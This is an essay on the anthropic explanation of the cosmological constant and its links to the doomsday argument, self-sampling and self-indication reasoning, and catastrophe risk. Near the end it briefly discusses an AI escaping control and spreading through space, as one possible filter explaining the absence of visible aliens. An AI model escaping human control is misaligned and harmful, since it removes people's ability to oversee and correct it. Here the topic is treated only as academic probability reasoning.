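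This is better agreement than the standard calculation gives, but the way De Simone and colleagues propose to choose a measure weakens it as evidence. No theory selects the scale-factor cutoff, and they recommend working out what each proposed measure predicts and keeping those that agree with observation. If the measured Λ helps to select the measure, it cannot also confirm the theory. However, the measure based on ordinary time fails for reasons unrelated to Λ, and some others fail because they make extreme values of the early density fluctuations overwhelmingly likely. A different kind of measure, which counts only the part of spacetime that a single observer can reach, also suppresses values of Λ more than about ten times ours. These results narrow the choice of measure but do not settle it.

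### Counting observers

Martel and colleagues estimated the number of observers from the amount of matter in large clumps, and had to choose the minimum clump size by hand. In *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant*, Sudoh, Totani and colleagues (2016) repeated the calculation with dark matter alone. With a minimum mass close to that of our galaxy, they found a 3.4% chance of a Λ as small as ours. With a minimum a thousand times lower, the chance fell to 0.58%. Stars form in galaxies that small, so the higher minimum looked like a convenient assumption.

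Sudoh and colleagues then replaced the minimum with a physical model of how gas cools, forms stars and explodes in supernovae as galaxies merge, using settings that reproduce observed galaxies. They ran it for many values of Λ, kept everything else fixed, and took the number of observers to be proportional to the mass of stars 15 billion years after the big bang. The model needs no separate minimum because supernovae blow gas out of small galaxies, which therefore contribute few stars. The chance of a Λ as small as ours was 6.7%, and the median was 11 times the observed value. When they counted only galaxies richer in heavy elements than the Sun, the chance rose to 9.0%.

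Later work is less favourable to the explanation. Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018), in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant with EAGLE Simulations*, simulated universes with Λ from zero up to 300 times ours. Even a tenfold increase had little effect on how many stars formed, because star formation in our universe peaked about 3.5 billion years after the big bang, before the expansion began to accelerate. They concluded that the effect of Λ on galaxies is too gradual to explain the observed value by itself, and that the explanation's success depends crucially on the measure used to assign probabilities across the multiverse.

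*The Impact of the Cosmological Constant on Past and Future Star Formation* (Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser, 2024) used an analytic model to extend the range to 100,000 times our Λ and counted all the stars that would ever form. The share of ordinary matter that becomes stars peaks at about 27%, when Λ is between 0.01 and 1 times our value, and drops below 5% only above 100 times our value. With a flat prior, the median observer measures 539 times our Λ, and the chance of measuring a value no larger than ours is 0.5%.

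Weinberg's argument passes Vilenkin's 95% criterion in the calculation by Sudoh and colleagues but fails it in the one by Sorini and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from how quickly star formation declines as Λ grows, which is hard to check because astronomers can calibrate their models in only one universe. A scale-factor cutoff would probably improve the result of Sorini and colleagues, since it removes much of the weight at large Λ regardless of how galaxies form stars. But the anthropic explanation's success would then depend largely on the measure, which has the least independent support of any part of the explanation.

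### When several constants vary

All these calculations vary Λ and hold everything else fixed. In the landscape, other constants vary too, and Weinberg's limit on Λ depends on some of them. The limit grows as the cube of the density excess that starts a galaxy, so clustering depends on Λ/σ³, where σ is the typical size of the early density fluctuations. If σ is ten times larger, galaxies can form with Λ a thousand times larger. The amount of matter per photon has an even stronger effect. It is raised to the fourth power in the combination that Dàvila takes from Tegmark and colleagues (2006), so doubling it raises the limit sixteenfold.

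If large fluctuations are common in the multiverse, a typical observer might see both a large σ and a very large Λ. Graesser and colleagues (2004) derived the distribution of σ from simple models of inflation and found that our universe would generally be quite atypical. However, Tegmark and Rees (1998) argued that observers could exist only within a limited range of σ. In their account, fluctuations more than about ten times ours would make galaxies so dense that passing stars would disrupt planetary orbits, while with fluctuations less than a tenth of ours, gas might never cool into stars. This range still allows a Λ a thousand times larger than ours. Sorini and colleagues suggest that variation in other constants might save the anthropic argument, but it might also weaken it further, depending on the prior for σ, which is unknown.

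Banks, Dine and Gorbatov raised a different problem in their 2003 reply to Susskind. If only the need for observers selects a vacuum, its constants should be scattered across the range that life tolerates, and some are not. One angle in the theory of the strong nuclear force measures how far that force violates a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Experiments show that the angle is below about 10⁻¹⁰, although a far larger value would be harmless to life. Protons also last at least 10³⁴ years, many orders of magnitude longer than life requires.

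Defenders can answer that ordinary mechanisms explain these two facts. A hypothetical field called the axion would drive the angle to zero, and a symmetry could protect the proton from decay. This answer is reasonable, but it requires vacua with such mechanisms to be common among those that contain observers. Defenders who give it also concede that selection by observers does not explain everything that looks finely tuned, which leaves open whether a mechanism also explains Λ.

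### Smolin, Susskind and falsifiability

The physicist Lee Smolin argued in 2004 that the anthropic principle cannot yield any falsifiable prediction and so has no place in science. He and Susskind debated this in letters published on the website Edge. Smolin argued that Weinberg's apparent success depends on neither life nor a multiverse, because we can infer that Λ is not large from the fact that we observe galaxies, which a large Λ would have prevented. He wrote that if astronomers had measured a Λ above the limit, nobody would have given up the multiverse, and physicists would instead have looked for a mistake in the theory of how galaxies form.

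This is correct about the bound, because inferring a limit on Λ from the existence of galaxies works equally well in a single universe. It does not apply to Martel and colleagues' prediction, which required a population of regions and a typical observer. A sufficiently small Λ would have contradicted that prediction even though galaxies exist. Smolin replied that the prediction depends on which constants are allowed to vary, and the later calculations have given him a good deal of support.

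Smolin also offered an alternative, cosmological natural selection, in which each black hole produces a new universe with slightly different constants, so most universes have constants that favour black holes. He derived from this that no neutron star should be heavier than about 1.6 Suns. Susskind replied that eternal inflation creates new regions far faster than black holes could, so selection by reproduction would favour vacua with the largest Λ, and ours is clearly not one of them. Smolin's theory was at least testable in the sense he demanded, and astronomers have since measured neutron stars of about two Suns, which contradicts the limit he gave in 2004.

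Susskind rejected the demand that a theory be falsifiable. He said that critics had called many good ideas unfalsifiable, including quarks, and that scientists rather than philosophers should decide what counts as good method. In *Not Even Wrong* (2006), Peter Woit argues that a theory with so many vacua can accommodate almost any experimental result and therefore predicts nothing. He says string theorists used the landscape as an excuse when they should have treated it as a sign that the theory had failed.

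Weinberg's *Living in the Multiverse* offers a more careful defence than Susskind's. Weinberg argues that a theory can include things no one can observe, as long as enough of its predictions can be tested to give confidence in the rest. Physicists believe in quarks for similar reasons, though no one can isolate one. A theory that correctly gave the masses of the known particles and also implied a multiverse would be good evidence for regions nobody can see. Weinberg does not claim that string theory has reached that point, and he implies that his own confidence in the multiverse is limited.

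Joseph Polchinski, whose calculation with Bousso gave the landscape its vast number of vacua, put the probability of a multiverse at 94%. In *Why Trust a Theory? Some Further Remarks* (2016), he defended the use of such estimates but said the figure was far from his main point. He recalled that he had strongly disliked the anthropic explanation and had hoped Λ would turn out to be zero. He considered the discovery of a small positive value, after every other approach had failed for decades, real evidence for that explanation. He also argued that string theory is hard to test because the Planck length is so small, and that this fact about nature is no reason to think the theory false.

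Polchinski is right that a proposal can be true and hard to test. Woit's complaint still applies to the landscape as a source of predictions, because nobody has yet derived a particle mass or any other measured number from it. The case for a multiverse therefore depends heavily on Λ, for which the calculated odds now range from about one in ten to one in 200. Those odds are also harder to interpret than they were in 1997, when Martel and colleagues said in advance what would refute them, because everyone who has refined the calculation since 1998 has known the measured value of Λ.

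### Evolving dark energy

Current measurements of dark energy, the general name for whatever makes the universe's expansion accelerate, bear on the explanation without the same hindsight. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for vacuum energy. In the simplest anthropic models, Λ differs between vacua but is fixed within each one, so astronomers should find w = −1 at every epoch.

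The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, tests this by mapping galaxies. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 500 million light years apart, after allowing for expansion. Cosmologists compare that distance with its apparent size at different redshifts to work out how fast the universe was expanding. They fit the results with w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

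*DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, March 2025) covered more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from the survey's first three years. Combined with measurements of the microwave background, the data fitted an evolving dark energy better than a constant one by 3.1 standard deviations. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which of three supernova collections was used.

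Later analyses have narrowed that spread. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe corrections that lowered the highest figure to about 3.2 and raised the lowest to the same level. They then merged two of the collections into a consistent set of 2,884 supernovae and combined it with data from DESI and the microwave background. Their best fit is w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60, which differs from a constant by 3.3 standard deviations, or 3.1 by a slightly different method. If dark energy were constant, a discrepancy that large would occur by chance roughly once in 500 to 1,000 trials. Physicists usually require five standard deviations before announcing a discovery. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises the evolving model for its extra parameters, favours that model only weakly.

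Other evidence is mixed. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (Mukherjee, 2026) uses the slight distortion of 25 million galaxy images by intervening matter to estimate w at −0.94, with an uncertainty of about 0.07. This is consistent with a cosmological constant, and Mukherjee concludes that the signal of evolving dark energy comes mainly from distance measurements. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the Edinburgh astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by DESI's result, and reports that George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident the team has misinterpreted it.

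If dark energy is evolving, the simplest anthropic models are wrong, because the energy of a fixed vacuum cannot change, but this would not rule out anthropic selection. Huang (2026), in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, combines a negative Λ with an extremely light axion field whose positive energy currently outweighs it. As the field rolls down its potential, dark energy weakens, and the universe eventually collapses.

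Huang thinks counting observers is hopeless, and instead weights each universe by how long it stays habitable. The habitable period starts when matter can collapse into galaxies like ours and ends when the potential energy, including Λ, becomes negative. It typically lasts a few tens of billions of years. With a flat prior for Λ, an observer at a random time in this period has about a 40% chance of finding that matter makes up between 10% and 90% of the total density. Other definitions of the endpoint give chances between 31% and 48%. The coincidence between matter and dark energy therefore needs no special explanation in this model, although 10% to 90% is a wide range.

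The model makes a narrower prediction for universes with our density of matter. The field should start almost frozen and then speed up, so w should rise above −1 faster than for a slowly rolling field. When Huang fits a field of this type to DESI, supernova and microwave background data, the result differs from a constant Λ by 2.7 standard deviations. A standard comparison that accounts for the additional parameters favors the field only weakly over a constant Λ.

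The two-number formula for w fits even better, but with the values that Camilleri and colleagues found, w was below −1 until the universe reached about 77% of its present size. An ordinary field, such as Huang's axion, cannot have w below −1. If this behaviour were confirmed, it would count against Huang's model as well as against a constant Λ.

DESI has since finished its planned survey, having mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. The first dark energy results from all five years of data should appear in 2027, according to Berkeley Lab's *DESI completes planned 3D map of the universe and continues exploring*. Those results could rule out a constant Λ or make Huang's alternative unnecessary.

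## From the cosmological constant to human extinction and AI risk

Weinberg's prediction of Λ assumes that we are typical among observers in different regions. If we are also typical among all the people who will ever live, humanity is likely to die out earlier than other evidence suggests. Whether the success of Weinberg's prediction makes that conclusion more credible depends on how much the two inferences have in common.

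Several writers connect the anthropic explanation of the cosmological constant with the argument about human extinction, mostly in passing. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that modern cosmology implies that someone, somewhere, makes every possible observation. He wrote in his abstract in the Anthropic Preprint Archive's *Applications in Cosmology* that observations can test such a theory only with "something like the Self-Sampling Assumption", which is also the basis of the argument about extinction. Olum (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Number of Possible Observers*, calls this assumption essentially Vilenkin's principle of mediocrity, applied to individuals instead of civilisations. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, cite Vilenkin's 1995 paper, which contains his first estimate of Λ, when they treat each of us as a randomly chosen human.

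Dàvila compares Weinberg's calculation with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 in a later one. If you hold an emerald and don't know the date, you should bet heavily on the later century. Dàvila considers the parallel instructive but incomplete, because cosmologists must also work out which physical conditions produce observers.

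None of these writers argues from Λ to AI risk. The two are connected indirectly, through some arguments about AI that use the same rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA), which Dennis Dieks introduced in 1992, adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so a hypothesis with ten times as many observers gets ten times the weight. Some people accept SSA alone, while those who accept SIA normally combine it with SSA.

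The choice matters in the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and Leslie developed. Suppose you are roughly the 10¹¹th human, and that the total will eventually be either 2 × 10¹¹ or 2 × 10¹⁴. Suppose also that, judging only by threats such as war and disease, you think the two totals equally likely. Under SSA, the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total, so your rank is a thousand times more probable if the total is small:

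P(small | rank) = (½ ÷ 2×10¹¹) / (½ ÷ 2×10¹¹ + ½ ÷ 2×10¹⁴) = 1000/1001 ≈ 99.9%.

SIA first makes the large total a thousand times as probable as the small one, because it includes a thousand times as many people. Your birth rank then favours the small total by the same factor, so the probability of each returns to 50%.

Even under SSA, the result depends on the starting probability. If you initially gave the small total a 1% chance, the argument would raise it to 91%. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (2002) stresses that if the argument is sound, people have underestimated the risk of early extinction, but the argument alone does not determine how large that risk is.

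SIA avoids this conclusion but faces an objection from Bostrom. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes the objection with two equally plausible cosmologies, one with ten trillion intelligent species and the other with ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA would consider the first a trillion times more likely and would keep believing it despite almost any experimental evidence against it. Olum nevertheless defends SIA, whereas Ćirković (2004), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds no compelling reason to accept it.

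### What the rules imply about a multiverse

Λ cannot settle this dispute because SSA and SIA make the same prediction about it. A toy multiverse might have 100 observers, 90 in regions where Λ is small and 10 where it is larger. Under SSA, an observer has a 90% chance of finding a small Λ. SIA gives the theory as a whole more weight, but this doesn't change the proportion of observers who find a small Λ, so the chance is still 90%. The doomsday argument needs SSA without SIA, and a successful prediction of Λ provides no evidence for that combination.

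SSA and SIA give different results when we compare the multiverse with another theory. Suppose an equally plausible theory has a single universe with 10 observers and a small Λ, and we then measure a small Λ. Under SSA, the probability of this measurement is 90% if the multiverse theory is true and 100% if the single-universe theory is true, so the multiverse's probability is 47%. SIA weights each theory by the number of observers who measure a small Λ, 90 in the multiverse and 10 in the single universe, so the multiverse's probability is 90%. If the multiverse were infinite, SIA would overwhelmingly favour it before anyone measured anything.

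Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and Explanation in the Multiverse*, make such a comparison without relying on SIA. They compare the multiverse with a theory in which Λ is a single unexplained number that could lie anywhere below the supersymmetry-breaking energy scale. The observed value is at least 10⁶⁰ times more probable under the multiverse, a difference they call decisive. But most of this advantage comes from including values of Λ that would leave a single universe empty. If we take it as given that the single universe contains observers, its Λ must also be small, and the factor of 10⁶⁰ largely disappears.

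### Neal's alternative

Neal, a statistician at Toronto, rejects both assumptions because they depend on an arbitrary reference class. He proposes full non-indexical conditioning, in which you use everything you remember, but only as evidence that someone with those memories exists, without adding that this person is you. A theory gains support in proportion to the probability it gives to such a person existing.

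The doomsday argument then fails because whether someone with your memories exists depends on what happened before your birth and during your life, not on how many people live afterwards. Your birth rank therefore leaves the two totals equally likely.

Neal also applies his method to Susskind's landscape. He supposes that there are 10⁵⁰⁰ sets of physical laws, of which 10¹⁰ allow intelligent life and 10⁶ are compatible with what you remember. In the landscape theory, each set holds in some universe. In the rival theory, only one set is mathematically consistent, though nobody yet knows which, and all universes obey it. Under SSA alone, universes without observers don't count against the landscape, so its chance of matching your observations is 10⁶/10¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴. The rival's chance is 10⁶/10⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁹⁴. Your observations therefore favor the landscape by 10⁴⁹⁰ to one, before anyone has done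 the mathematics that could reveal a unique set of laws.

Neal considers this unreasonable, since the search for unique laws may be unlikely to succeed, but not that unlikely. Susskind never states such odds, but Neal thinks they follow from his logic. Full non-indexical conditioning favors neither theory. The rival theory will probably produce nobody like you, but if its laws are suitable, it produces people like you in far more universes than the landscape does.

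Neal also objects to the weight Susskind gives to Λ being so close to zero but not exactly zero. He imagines a quantity that permits life only between 0.3181 and 0.3192, and that experimenters measure at about 0.3186. If someone then proposes a plausible theory in which it equals 1/π, or about 0.3183, confidence in an anthropic explanation should fall even though the match is imperfect. Likewise, the narrow range of Λ suitable for life includes zero, which may be a sign that some theory makes Λ small. This warning is fair but has little force until someone produces such a theory.

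Neal's method has a serious limitation in an infinite universe, which is where Susskind needs it. Someone with your memories exists there whatever else is true, so their existence isn't evidence for anything. Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now. Garriga and Vilenkin instead start from all observers with identical information and ask what fraction will see each result of the next experiment. This works in an infinite multiverse, provided physicists can agree on a measure.

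### Real and possible observers

In the multiverse that Weinberg's argument requires, regions with different values of Λ all exist, and we don't know which kind we live in. The doomsday argument instead compares two possible futures, only one of which will happen. This difference is crucial because the doomsday argument fails if both alternatives are real.

Bostrom shows this by imagining a million small civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each. A random person is a thousand times more likely to belong to a large civilisation than to a small one. But only one in a thousand members of a large civilisation is among its first 200 billion people, as we are. The two factors cancel, so the chance that humanity is a small civilisation remains what we estimated from the evidence about war, disease and other threats.

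Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, point out that eternal inflation produces infinitely many civilisations of both kinds. The cosmology Susskind uses to explain Λ therefore removes the usual reason for thinking our own civilisation is doomed.

Knobe and colleagues still assume typicality. They argue that we don't know what fraction of civilisations last long, and that if the fraction were high, a random observer would be unlikely to live as early in a civilisation's history as we do. They therefore conclude that most civilisations die young and that ours probably will too. They call this universal doomsday.

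Gerig and colleagues work out how strong the effect is. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that last long, and let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. The chance that a random observer lives in a civilisation that has not yet grown large is

1 / (1 + f(R − 1)).

If every value of f is equally likely at first and R is a million, our chance of long-term survival falls from 50% to about 7%. The classic argument would reduce it to one in a million.

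Other starting assumptions give very different answers. Gerig and colleagues consider an unknown number of threats, with half of all civilisations surviving each one. In their example, the chance of survival is about 2% if the probability of facing many threats falls off steeply, as in a bell curve, and about four in a million if it falls off more slowly. The two cases begin with similar chances of survival, so small differences in assumptions about threats that nobody has identified can greatly change the result.

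Universal doomsday and the Λ prediction both rely on counting real observers in many places. Universal doomsday also requires comparing possible universes with different values of f, which the Λ prediction doesn't, and SIA would cancel the effect. Gerig and colleagues acknowledge that they disagree among themselves about SIA. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) argues that a version of the doomsday argument holds with or without SIA, and estimates the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century.

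If the universal doomsday argument is sound, it raises the probability only of threats that shorten the lives of civilisations generally. Knobe and colleagues give the example of a process that fills most solar systems with asteroids, which they contrast with a single asteroid heading for Earth. They do not discuss AI, but by the same reasoning the argument would raise the probability that advanced AI is dangerous to any civilisation that builds it, but not the probability that developers on Earth are unusually careless.

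### Mechanism, reference class and measurement

Physicists can estimate how Λ affects the number of observers because they understand how vacuum energy stops galaxies from forming. No comparable theory connects nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI with the number of people who will ever live. In the doomsday argument, each hypothesis specifies a total population, so any information about the causes of extinction has to be included in the starting probabilities.

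The choice of reference class also matters much more for extinction than for Λ. Vilenkin reports that George Efstathiou predicted Λ by counting, roughly, the observers who had evolved by the present time, whereas Vilenkin counted all observers who would ever live. Once an error in Efstathiou's original calculation was corrected, their predictions were nearly identical. In the doomsday argument, if the class includes only people born so far, your birth rank is one of 10¹¹ possible ranks under both hypotheses, so the probability of the small total stays at 50% instead of rising to 99.9%.

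Counting civilisations instead of people has a similar effect. Garriga and Vilenkin imagine equal numbers of large and small civilisations, each with one astronomer. An astronomer should give even odds that hers is large, while an ordinary citizen should think a large one more likely. They say the choice matters only if the size of the civilisation is unknown and is relevant to the outcome. They consider this case unlikely, but it is the situation in the doomsday argument.

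Finally, astronomers could measure Λ, and a much smaller value would have refuted the prediction, whereas nobody can measure humanity's total population in advance. A critic might object that a Cro-Magnon using the doomsday argument would have been badly wrong. Bostrom answers that if everyone guesses that they are not in the first tenth of all humans, 90% will be right. But 90% would be right whether human history is short or long, so we can't use this fact to infer which it will be. The success with Λ supports reasoning from typicality when a theory describes a real population and an observation can check the result, but the classic doomsday argument meets neither condition.

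### Estimating the risk of catastrophe

Some selection arguments about catastrophe are closer to the Λ case. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) begin by observing that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not prove that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped however common such events were.

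Tegmark and Bostrom use Earth's age instead. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the big bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. If something regularly sterilised whole regions of space, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, and most observers would live on early ones. Tegmark and Bostrom multiply the estimated rate of planet formation at each time t by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. A planet as late as ours would be very surprising if τ were short, so they conclude with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

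Like Weinberg, Tegmark and Bostrom assume that we are typical among real observers in different places, and they have a physical model of where those observers live. They also assume that the danger is roughly constant over time and strikes regions before their planets form. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes the assumption that the danger strikes before planets form. If a danger affects only planets that already exist, we can learn nothing about it from Earth's late formation. Hostile robots, for example, would be more likely to colonise existing planets than to wait for new ones.

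In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use Earth's formation date mainly to limit the risk of vacuum decay, which spreads too fast for anyone to see it destroy other places first. For black holes and exotic matter, they can also point to the other planets, which are still intact. Their limit does not generally cover dangers that civilisations create for themselves, so it is no reason to think that AI built on Earth is safe.

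The anthropic shadow is a supposed bias in estimates of natural risks. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record understates the frequency of catastrophes that could have prevented our existence. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the idea with a supervolcano that erupts with probability P and, if it erupts, leaves humans able to evolve or survive with probability Q. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, only 9% of surviving populations have an eruption in their past.

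Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this neglects the base rate of survival, which is higher where catastrophes are rare. Suppose P is either 50% or 10%, with Q still at 10%. Among survivors, 91% have a clean record if P is 50%, and 99% do if P is 10%. From these figures alone, a clean record would be almost no evidence about P. But the chance of surviving at all is 55% in the first case and 91% in the second. Multiplying the figures gives a 50% or 90% chance of surviving with a clean record, the same chances we would have used without correcting for selection.

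The shadow therefore remains only if survival does not count as evidence. That could be so if there are enough planets for some observers to survive under either hypothesis and the reference class contains only survivors. In the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford accepts the need for many planets but criticises the dependence on one particular reference class. This dependence makes the anthropic shadow a weak basis for raising risk estimates. Like Weinberg's argument, it starts from the fact that nobody observes places without observers, but it also requires counting only survivors. It has little direct bearing on AI, because there is no long record of past AI catastrophes to correct.

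### Evolution, AI and the silence of space

Selection effects bear on the question of how hard it is to build AI. One might argue that since unguided evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce something similar. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Bostrom examine the objection that every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a vast number. Under SSA, if the universe is large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even when this is hard, our own evolution is little evidence that intelligence evolves easily. SIA favours the hypothesis that it evolves easily, because more observers would then exist.

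Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that we were not bound to observe just because we exist. Crows and octopuses, for example, evolved considerable intelligence in lineages separate from ours. Like the explanation of Λ, the argument relies on the idea that observers see only the places where they could arise. It also assumes that what was hard for evolution is hard for engineers. That assumption matters less now than in 2012, because researchers can judge the difficulty of engineering intelligence much more directly from the AI systems they have built.

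Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, applied SIA to the absence of visible alien civilisations in her 2010 post *SIA says AI is no big threat*. Since we see no sign of other civilisations, something must usually prevent dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson calls this obstacle the great filter. SIA makes it more likely that many civilisations reach our stage, which implies that most of the filter lies ahead of us.

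An AI that escaped control and spread through space would not explain the silence, because it would be visible. If we were about to create one, we would have to be the first in our part of the universe to do so, and species at our stage would have to be rare. SIA gives this possibility little weight. On Grace's argument, this kind of AI takeover is therefore less likely, and other ways for civilisations to fail are more likely.

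Like Weinberg, Grace weighs possibilities by the number of observers, but she needs SIA to compare different possible universes. The Λ prediction does not require SIA. She also assumes that an expanding AI would be visible from far away, but if it expanded at almost the speed of light, we would not see it until shortly before it arrived.

Neal draws a milder conclusion from the same lack of contact with other species. Someone who remembers an undisturbed Earth is more likely to exist if other species rarely spread through space, and they might rarely do so because they destroy themselves. In his worked example, the estimate for a single factor in a species' success, such as its chance of avoiding self-destruction, falls from 11.1% to between 8.9% and 9.7%, depending on how much opportunity other species had to reach us.
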